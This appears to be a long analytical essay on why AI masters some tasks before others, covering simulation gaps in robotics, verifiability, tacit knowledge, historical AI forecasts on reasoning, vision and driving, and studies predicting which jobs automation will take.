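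Objects are harder to simulate. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the differences between simulations and the real world, lists contact, deformation and variation in materials among the things that remain difficult to simulate. *Sumo* (2026) gives the example of rubber tyres, from tests in which a four-legged Spot robot pushed, dragged and stacked large objects. The tyres bend, and current simulators struggle to reproduce the friction between them.

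Some tasks may be harder for robots to learn because they take so much work to simulate. *VIRAL* (2025), a study of humanoid robots trained in simulation, says that engineers could simulate scooping rice, picking up noodles with tongs or cutting garlic. But they would have to tune the material properties separately for each scene, and doing this for the huge variety of everyday objects could take more work than recording real examples.

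If this explanation is right, robots should master tasks with rigid parts before tasks with soft or wet ones. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) uses simulation to train a humanoid to open doors, which are rigid panels on hinges. Some assembly and table-top rearrangement skills have also transferred from simulation to real robots, so the easier tasks include some manipulation as well as locomotion. Writing for the chip company Nvidia, Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that researchers are now using simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. Nvidia sells the tools for this, but the work is still a useful test. If robots become good at aligning gears well before they can make a bed, that will support the simulation explanation.

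Practising in simulation has a drawback that Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. The Hindustan Times explains that the robot repeats its routine as if blindfolded, so it can't adapt and falls over when it meets a kerb, a wall or a small child. Engineers can add random obstacles to the simulation, but only of kinds they have thought of. Some companies instead use world models, which learn from recordings to generate an interactive video of a scene. These models work poorly in situations the recordings don't cover, so companies still have to collect data in the real world. A robot's backflip on a stage is therefore poor evidence that it could cross a busy kitchen.

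### Answers that a computer can check

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, proposes that the easier an answer is to check, the easier it is to train AI to find it. Training works best, he says, when everyone agrees on what a good answer is and a checker can judge an answer within seconds, judge many at once, track quality closely and rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. A sudoku solution is easy to check, but a new diet that takes a moment to invent takes years to test. Wei predicts that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. The order in which AI learns tasks isn't fixed, because people can make a task easier to check, for instance by writing an answer key or a set of tests for a program.

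Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. He also notes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular. This selection bias weakens his evidence, because nearly all the solved benchmarks would be easy to check even if that didn't make a task easier to learn.

In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposes a similar rule, based on how far a machine can practise a task. To practise, the machine must be able to start again, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. He expects machines to improve quickly at mathematics, coding and puzzles, and more slowly at creative or strategic work and work that depends on context and common sense.

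Karpathy's conditions explain why some easily checked physical tasks are still hard. Anyone can see whether a robot has lifted a can, but each attempt takes time, and someone has to put the can back afterward. A simulation avoids both problems if the simulated can behaves like a real one.

### Skills that people cannot explain

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face or ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules they follow, so a programmer can't write those rules down. In 2014 the economist David Autor applied this idea to jobs. He argued that computers had replaced clerical and production workers whose tasks could be reduced to clear instructions, but had made little headway with cleaning or persuasion. Moravec's paradox gives no reason to expect persuasion to be hard for machines, so the two ideas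 lead to different predictions about much professional work.

Polanyi's point was a better guide when people wrote programs by hand. Karpathy says that in about 1980 the best predictor of automation was whether somebody could specify the task, and that now it is whether somebody can verify the result. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, although strong players can't fully explain how they judge a position. Skills that people can't explain may still be hard for language models to learn, because people don't write them down.

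### Running and handling objects

The explanations put some tasks in different places, as a rough application to four of them shows.

| Explanation | Running | Handling soft objects | Proving new theorems | Open research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Late | Late | Early | Early |
| Scarce records | Late | Late | Early | Unclear |
| Simulation | Early | Late | No prediction | No prediction |
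| Feedback | Early | Late | Early | Late |
| Tacit knowledge | Late | Late | Late | Late |

(Research is unclear under scarce records because the web holds countless finished papers but few accounts of abandoned ideas. Theorems are late under tacit knowledge because mathematicians can state the rules of proof but not how they find one.)

The feedback explanation fits all four outcomes so far, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the people who proposed the newer explanations already knew some of the results.

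By 2026 a robot had run 100 metres faster than any human, while Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence was telling Understanding AI that picking up a Coke can is "very, very difficult". Simulation explains why running came first. Evolution doesn't, because selection has worked heavily on both skills, and if anything running should be harder, since animals moved about long before any of them had hands. A shortage of written instructions doesn't explain it either, since people don't write down how to handle objects or how to keep their balance.

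But robots may simply have better legs than hands, which complicates the comparison. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects locomotion to improve first, then grasping and then fine dexterity. *Jensen Huang is calling it* (Jacobs, 2026) quotes him blaming the difficulty of building hands and the lack of touch. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, can help separate the limits of the body from those of the software. According to Understanding AI, people were almost certainly controlling the Tesla robots that served drinks at an event in 2024. If so, the hands were good enough for bar work but the software wasn't. This is weaker evidence about tasks that depend on touch, such as finding a key in a pocket.

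Some of the apparent gap between running and handling objects also comes from comparing controlled settings with uncontrolled ones. The sprinting robot had a clear track, whereas a robot handling objects usually meets unfamiliar ones. Factory robots have picked up identical parts from the same places for decades, and a robot that sprints on a track may still trip over a kerb.

### Checkable mathematics and open research

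Erdil placed both mathematics and AI research among the tasks machines would learn early, because both are recent human skills at which people's abilities vary widely. If the feedback explanation is right, mathematics should be the easier of the two for machines. A proof is right or wrong, and a computer can check every step of one written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Judging whether an AI paper has answered its question can take an expert days.

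AI has progressed quickly in mathematics. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model it had given about 4,000 problems. The company said the manuscripts included solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of open problems.

Computers have checked only part of this work, though. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Readers can also misjudge what a Lean check covers. In September OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026),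 a Cambridge team found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof, although the team's leader thinks the code contains a valid solution.

A result from July 2025 fits the feedback explanation less well. An OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former winners graded them by hand. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, the mathematician Terence Tao had said a month earlier that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those" during training. OpenAI said that it had not trained the model specifically for the olympiad. Perhaps practice on problems whose answers can be checked automatically also makes a model better at writing proofs that only people can check. If skills carry over in this way, it is less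 clear why open research should lag.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents directly on open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were about the personas that language models adopt and about detecting changes in the data reaching a certain kind of model. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage and an additional budget for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and rejected both.

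The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and began with ideas much like the authors'. But they dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for faults that the authors later found too. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

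Feedback explains this split well. An agent can see when a program crashes, but it gets no such signal when it gives up on a good idea too soon. Tacit knowledge explains the split about as well, since researchers struggle to say how they know that a result is good enough. Neither explains every failure. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a program could have checked, and both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents lost track of their instructions as the days went by, so the length of the work was probably a problem in itself.

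Two rejections are also weak evidence that research is harder than mathematics. Even if each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had solved a different problem, the model would have succeeded on only 18% of the 4,000. An agent with that success rate would fail two tasks in a row about two-thirds of the time. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Experts had failed for years to solve some of the mathematical problems, whereas the research questions had already been answered in the two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and the team discloses that some of its core members, including Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

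The AI reviewers may matter most for a forecast. If they can reliably recognise good research, laboratories could use their verdicts as the automatic score that research has lacked. Progress should then be quick, if lack of feedback is what has held it back. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers are that reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

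## Past predictions about reasoning, vision and driving

Forecasters who publish a date take more of a risk than people who explain known results. The best-known forecasts about reasoning, computer vision and driving each started from something machines had recently done, so we can use them to test how well people extrapolate from solved tasks.

### Reasoning

Simon and Newell (1958) predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon delivered the paper as a banquet speech in November 1957.

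Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the evidence at length. It consisted of a handful of programs. Simon, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written one that found proofs in logic. Another had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music, another designed small electric motors, one played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples.

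The fourth prediction failed. In the fuller wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, it allowed theories to take the form of qualitative statements only if those statements were about the characteristics of computer programs. Conversable Economist's version omits that condition and ends at "qualitative statements", which makes the prediction look impossible to get wrong, since most psychological theories already took that form.

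Simon and Newell guessed fairly well what computers would eventually do, but their other predictions came true about thirty years late. In 1996, a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess a year later. The prediction about music is harder to date because critics disagree, but by the 1990s David Cope's programs were writing passable imitations of Bach.

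Their own theorem program shows one reason for the delay. According to Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving*, it proved a few simple theorems, but its searches rapidly became far too slow. If ten steps are possible at each point, a program that tries everything must check 100,000 chains for a five-step proof and 10 billion for a ten-step one. The program used some rules of thumb, which can reduce these numbers, but its success with short proofs was still poor evidence that it could find long ones.

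Simon and Newell also made a broader claim, which failed for a different reason. They believed that computers had begun to solve ill-structured problems, and that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. They called a problem well-structured if someone could state it explicitly in numbers and solve it by a known and practical method. All other problems were ill-structured, including most of what executives decide. A problem might be ill-structured because it involves words, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, because its goal is vague, such as judging a school system, or because there is no practical method for solving it.

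But proving a theorem is ill-structured only in that it involves symbols and had no practical method that always worked. The goal is clear, and Simon and Newell pointed out that a simple procedure could check a proof. The same is true of winning at checkers. Of their examples, only the composing program had a vague goal, so they had little reason to expect that machines would soon write good sick-leave policies.

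Simon's most quoted forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". It comes from a 1960 essay, though writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that the forecast reads differently in context, because Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as handling rough and irregular surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

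Comparative advantage depends on who is relatively better. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave him the typing, because an hour of her surgery is worth far more than an hour of her typing. Similarly, people could keep a job that machines do better if the machines' lead in other jobs is larger.

Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the predictions in Simon's 1960 essay had held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones, though Langlois was writing long before chatbots. He quotes Simon's list of human strengths: a brain that can tackle any sort of problem, flexible senses and hands, and legs that can carry all this over rough ground. Simon therefore put handling objects among the last human strengths 28 years before Moravec's *Mind Children*, but unlike Moravec, he put general problem solving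 there too. Still, Simon predicted which jobs people would keep much better than he predicted when machines would be able to do everything.

The mathematician I. J. Good came closer to Moravec's view of what is hard, but he still predicted success too early. In 1962 he suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, with only about a million of those years in human form, so going from the lizard to the baby and then to Newton should be comparatively easy. Muehlhauser reports that Good guessed 1978 for all this. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

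Forecasters in 1970 had more impressive programs to extrapolate from. At MIT, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU followed typed English instructions to move blocks around a simulated table and could answer questions about what it had done and why. At the Stanford Research Institute, STRIPS planned actions for a wheeled robot called Shakey. These programs worked because a programmer could list everything in their small worlds and everything each action would change, which nobody can do for a kitchen or a contract dispute.

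The computer scientist Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, recalled that it was in "explosive growth". He said that a few years later the problems looked harder and "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". By 1977 Winograd himself was comparing AI to medieval alchemy.

The most extreme forecast from this period may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also claimed that the robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that the laboratory never demonstrated anything for him. Muehlhauser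 adds that Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky was certainly an optimist, and wrote in a 1967 book that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and later called it the first-step fallacy, a term that Mitchell traces to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Historians disagree about whether Dreyfus was perceptive or badly informed. Muehlhauser expected to find him badly informed, but after reading the report he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons, though he admits that he can't know how he would have judged it without hindsight. Dreyfus often wrote carelessly that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant that it was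 impossible for a computer programmed with the methods of the day, so anyone who took him literally would have been far too pessimistic.

By 1986 a reasoning program called R1, which helped configure orders for new computers, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. R1 was an expert system, a program that follows rules supplied by human experts. Mitchell says these systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the experts relied on common sense that nobody had put into the rules. A program could therefore be very valuable in a closed domain without bringing machines much closer to doing the rest of an expert's job.

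### Vision

In July 1966 Seymour Papert wrote *The Summer Vision Project*, a plan for MIT's summer workers. He wanted them to write programs that would divide a camera picture into objects and background, starting with balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. In August they would move on to more complicated objects, such as tools and cups. The final goal was a system that could name objects by matching them against a list of known ones.

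In the popular version of this story, Minsky told an undergraduate to spend the summer connecting a camera to a computer and getting it to describe what it saw. Papert had a more modest plan to build what he called a significant part of a visual system, which he chose partly because several people could work on separate pieces. Even this was far too ambitious, and decades later researchers were still struggling to make computers recognise cups.

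Papert had some reason for hope. Besides the program that distinguished letters, there was one Lawrence Roberts had written at MIT in 1963 that worked out the three-dimensional shapes of blocks from photographs. But as with theorems, success on the simplest cases was weak evidence about ordinary ones. Blocks have straight edges and flat faces, and Roberts could photograph them against a plain background. A cup on a real desk may be half hidden behind a book, with a shadow across it that looks like an edge.

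Some people at the time knew vision would be hard. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told a panel that pattern recognition was unusually difficult for computers. He thought it might need another type of machine, in which no component had a simple, describable function. That is a fair description of a modern neural network. Two years later, according to Muehlhauser, he wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets within the next decade or two without a breakthrough in understanding the brain, which also proved correct.

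After the early failures, vision was a standard example of what machines couldn't do until the 2012 round of a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Teams got about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories to train their programs on. Each program then had five guesses at the label for each new photograph, and made an error if all five were wrong. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, now known as AlexNet, got 15.3%, and the next best team got 26.2%.

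A forecaster in 2011 who assumed that the error rate would keep falling by 2.4 percentage points a year would have expected it to reach 15.3% in about 2015 and 5.1% in about 2020. Andrej Karpathy had an error rate of 5.1% when he labelled 1,500 of the photographs after practising the task. A network from Microsoft got below 4% in 2015. Two years of results are a poor basis for a trend, but the contest had produced no others by then.

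These figures measure only the naming of objects in photographs, which is one part of seeing. One practised volunteer is also a rough standard for human performance, especially when the categories include dozens of dog breeds. Mitchell points out that networks like these sometimes learn shortcuts that work only on the test, and that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture can fool them. Even so, object recognition was no longer the obvious example of something machines couldn't do.

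People who cited vision as a hard problem seldom gave a date, so it is difficult to say how wrong they were. The webcomic *xkcd* gave one as a joke in September 2014, when it showed a programmer asking for a research team and five years to build an app that checks whether a photograph is of a bird. Within a month, the photo-sharing site Flickr had put a working bird detector online. AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest two years before the comic appeared, so the news had been slow to spread. The comic came with a note containing the popular version of the 1966 story and the remark that people were still working on the problem half a century later.

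The pessimists wrongly assumed that vision would stay hard because it had been hard for so long. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan says that researchers had largely established the scientific ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. Researchers still needed powerful graphics chips and, Mitchell adds, huge datasets collected from the web. Neither would have appeared on a list of solved tasks. Moravec's original argument holds up fairly well because it blamed a shortage of computing power, whereas the popular version of the paradox gave no reason to expect vision to improve.

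### Driving

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. The best vehicle travelled just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's vehicle, Stanley, won. In November 2007 DARPA held a third contest on the streets of a closed air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic laws and share the roads with one another and with human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course of about 60 miles.

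The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane suggested in 2004 that driving would be very hard to automate, but a decade later the usual error was to expect self-driving cars too soon. Mitchell collects forecasts for 2020. In 2015 *The Guardian* told readers that they would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. A year later *Business Insider* predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and several car companies gave that year as their target. In 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that his company would have over a million cars with "full self-driving" software a year later.

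In 2021, Mitchell concluded that none of these predictions had come true. That conclusion is fair, but a more cautious prediction in 2015 that the public could hail a driverless car somewhere by 2020 would have been right. In October 2020 Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, began offering the public taxi rides with nobody in the driver's seat in part of the Phoenix area.

Driverless taxi services expanded slowly and unevenly. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and a little over a year later General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business. By the end of 2025 Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and Baidu was running driverless taxis in Wuhan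 and other Chinese cities.

Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that people were only just becoming aware of the driverless cars and trucks already on the road, and that some were pushing to ban them. He says these vehicles are already much safer than human drivers. The published comparisons favour Waymo, but they rely heavily on its own records and cover only the places where it has chosen to operate. Companies have expanded one area at a time, which is very different from the life in the back seat that *The Guardian* described.

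The races had shown that a car could drive itself under stated conditions. The forecasts depended on how rarely it would fail under all other conditions, and the races were far too short to measure that. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n miles without a failure, one can be about 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/n per mile. Even if the six finishers of 2007 had driven perfectly, their 360 or so miles couldn't have ruled out a serious failure every 120 miles. Somebody dies on American roads roughly once every 100 million miles driven, so by the same rule, driverless cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that they were at least that safe.

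### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell attributes overconfident predictions about AI to four fallacies. The fit between these and the three histories is loose.

| Fallacy | What people get wrong | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence | They treat success at one task as a step towards success at all of them | Reasoning; driving after the races |
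| Easy things are easy and hard things are hard | They expect machines to find the same things easy as people do | Vision in 1966 |
| The lure of wishful mnemonics | They name a program or test after the ability they hope it has | Reasoning; "full self-driving" |
| Intelligence is all in the brain | They assume that a mind needs enough computing and the right software, but no body | Possibly reasoning |

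Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says that young AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. Chess was hard for people, so it seemed to require the most intelligence, and a program that played it well seemed close to having general intelligence. Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

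The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonic" in 1976. He complained that researchers misled themselves about what a program did by calling its main loop "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether they could convince anyone that it understood something. Newell and Simon had called one of their programs the General Problem Solver. The same criticism applies to the "full self-driving" software that Musk promised. As Mitchell notes, Tesla later told California's regulators that the software could not drive autonomously.

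The claim that intelligence depends on the body is the hardest to assess. Language models have learned a good deal of common sense from text, although earlier programs like SHRDLU may have lacked it because they had never pushed a real block. Waymo's cars also drive without hunger or emotions, two of the human traits that Mitchell considers closely tied to intelligence.

All four fallacies explain why people expect machines to succeed too soon, but none explains why people were slow to see that object recognition was about to become easy for machines. The usual remedy for one of the fallacies is to remember that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, which makes underestimating progress like this more likely. A forecaster who had learned this lesson would have been prepared for the failure of 1966 but surprised by the success of 2012.

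There is also no simple way to correct for past errors. Chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell predicted, but multiplying every expert's estimate by four would have raised the five years in the joke about birds to twenty, when the task took less than a month.

### Why the famous failures are a poor sample

These stories are well known because the forecasters were badly wrong in interesting ways. Measuring how often forecasters are wrong requires a collection of predictions that weren't chosen for their fame. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the best-known attempt to build one. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine that can match people's mental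 abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the 50% date if the forecaster gave one, and the middle of the range if the forecaster gave a range. This can distort what people meant. AI Impacts (2015), a group that re-analysed the collection, pointed out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean about the same thing, but Armstrong's method could put them 50 years apart.

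The predicted dates varied enormously, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about them. The first is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan fell within five years of its end. The second is that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away, which is close enough to interest people but far enough that nobody will hold the forecaster to the prediction. They found weak support for this, since 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

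Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's. This became their paper's best-known finding, but it rests on a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how the person had reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" roughly meant relying on an expert's intuition without giving reasons. Moravec, Good and Rodney Brooks all appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong recounted with the forecasters sorted by occupation.

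| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Researchers who had chosen to work on general intelligence were much more optimistic than other AI researchers. This may be because they know more about it, or because people who expect a breakthrough soon are more likely to choose that career.

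Armstrong and Sotala give other reasons to distrust the forecasts. Experts in any field judge best when they get quick feedback, and people who predict human-level AI usually get none. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress through "grind" (steady work and money) from progress through "insight" (new ideas), and say that people are fairly good at predicting grind but much worse at predicting insight. The failure to foresee AlexNet fits this claim, since AlexNet depended partly on new training methods. Driving fits less well, because it looked like a matter of grind after 2007 and the carmakers still missed their target dates.

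The collection also can't show how often forecasters are right. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every dated prediction had either failed or named a date still in the future. None could have proved correct or too late. A collection of dated forecasts about vision might have included some that were too early, some that were correct and some that were too late, but nobody seems to have made one.

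The search was uneven. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in an edited version came from three groups. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had created the website that published most of those interviews, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the circle of futurists. Searchers with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

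Even a perfect search for past predictions finds only those that people chose to publish. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI papers contain no forecast of how fast the field would progress, and that doubters may have had less reason to write one. AI Impacts tested for this bias by comparing public statements with surveys, in which similar people made predictions because they were asked to. Around half of the surveys gave later dates than the public statements and the rest were roughly in line, with a difference on the order of a decade. These comparisons are rough, partly because some of the groups were very small.

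A survey from 1972 is especially useful because it comes from a period famous for its optimism. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives the median answer as 50 years, which is further away than in almost all later surveys. The poll's 67 respondents far outnumber the eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the MIRI collection. However, the poll offered only about five possible answers, and the scientists may have been more hopeful in 1957, before fifteen years of disappointment.

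Even the same person can be quoted as an example of both early doubt and early overconfidence. Shannon told the panel how difficult pattern recognition was, and Muehlhauser quotes this as an example of doubt. In the same year, Shannon also said he confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years, and Mitchell quotes that as an example of overconfidence. Moravec recalled that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. But in a letter of April 1972, now in the online archive SAILDART (1972), McCarthy wrote that "some fundamental discoveries have yet to be made" and that the goal might take five hundred years.

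Studying only famous cases can still help explain why a forecast failed. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examine five of them for that purpose, including Dreyfus's criticism. But these cases can't show how often forecasts succeed, and a wider search may not help much. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past forecasting exercises with horizons of ten years or more and found that many forecasts were too vague to score.

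Forecasts that come true on time attract much less attention than those that fail. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by about 1998. His forecast was off by a year, but it is much less well known than Simon's.

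## Forecasts of which jobs machines would take

Economists have used what machines can do to forecast employment. Levy and Murnane (2004), in *The New Division of Labor*, gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of what computers could not do. It involves so many factors, they wrote, that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, quote this passage to show how quickly such judgements become outdated. In October 2010, six years after the book appeared, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

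In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules and make people more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and at complex communication. They classed driving through a city and reading a scrawled cheque as tasks without such rules. In their book, Levy and Murnane therefore expected people who were good at expert thinking and complex communication to do best in the future.

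Levy and Murnane had assumed that the limits of the hand-written programs of their day would last. A program that learns from recordings of driving doesn't need anyone to work out the rules first, but driverless taxis still took another decade to reach the public.

### Seventy hand-labelled jobs

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, thought that automation was no longer limited to tasks that programmers could write rules for. They argued that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task that didn't involve one of three "bottlenecks". The first was perception and manipulation, such as finding and handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered home. The second was creative intelligence, because nobody could define what makes a new idea valuable clearly enough to program it. The third was social intelligence,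 which is needed to persuade people or care for them. At the time, chatbots were still failing to pass as human in an annual contest.

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations, choosing only those whose labels they felt surest about. They read descriptions of each job from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what workers do, and asked whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could perform its tasks, given enough data. They labelled a job 1 if the answer was yes for every task and 0 otherwise.

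They also took nine O\*NET ratings that matched the bottlenecks. Three covered finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working conditions, two covered originality and fine arts, and four covered social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. Most of these ratings measure how much of an ability the job demands. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium and open-heart surgery is high.

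Frey and Osborne trained a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones) to predict the 70 labels from the nine ratings. They then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. They called anything above 70% high risk, a group that covered 47% of American employment, or about 65 million jobs. They said these jobs were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

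To test the classifier, they trained it on half of the labelled jobs, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled not, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but they could still have been wrong, because a mistaken belief about machines that the labellers shared would appear in both halves. The test also covered only the jobs they had found easiest to label, and the other 632 were presumably harder.

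The forecast depended on what machines could do in 2013, because the labels were based on a question about state-of-the-art equipment and the bottlenecks were a list of what machines still did badly. Frey and Osborne expected most transport, office and factory work to be automated first, and thought management, science, education and the arts were the safest.

The averages for the two ends of their ranking show which bottlenecks mattered most.

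| O\*NET rating (average) | Low-risk jobs | High-risk jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 37 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 40 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 36 |
| Cramped working conditions | 19 | 31 |

The jobs at high risk demanded more dexterity than the safe ones, though they should have demanded less if manipulation were a bottleneck for machines. This may be partly because jobs that need dexterity often need little originality, so the averages can't isolate the effect of dexterity. The dexterity scale also measures how hard a task is for people. Packing oranges is easier than surgery for a person, but a robot's success depends more on whether every orange arrives in the same place.

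Frey and Osborne argued that data was the deciding factor in whether a job could be automated, yet none of the nine ratings measures how much data a job produces. They wrote that large databases of code might eventually let algorithms learn to program, and that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable". Their classifier nevertheless put software engineers at low risk, which was a worse forecast than their written argument.

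### How 47% became 9%

Most jobs are bundles of tasks, and two people with the same job title may do different ones. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, therefore replaced the average description of each occupation with a survey in which individual workers reported what they did. (The OECD is a club of mostly rich countries, and it commissioned the paper.)

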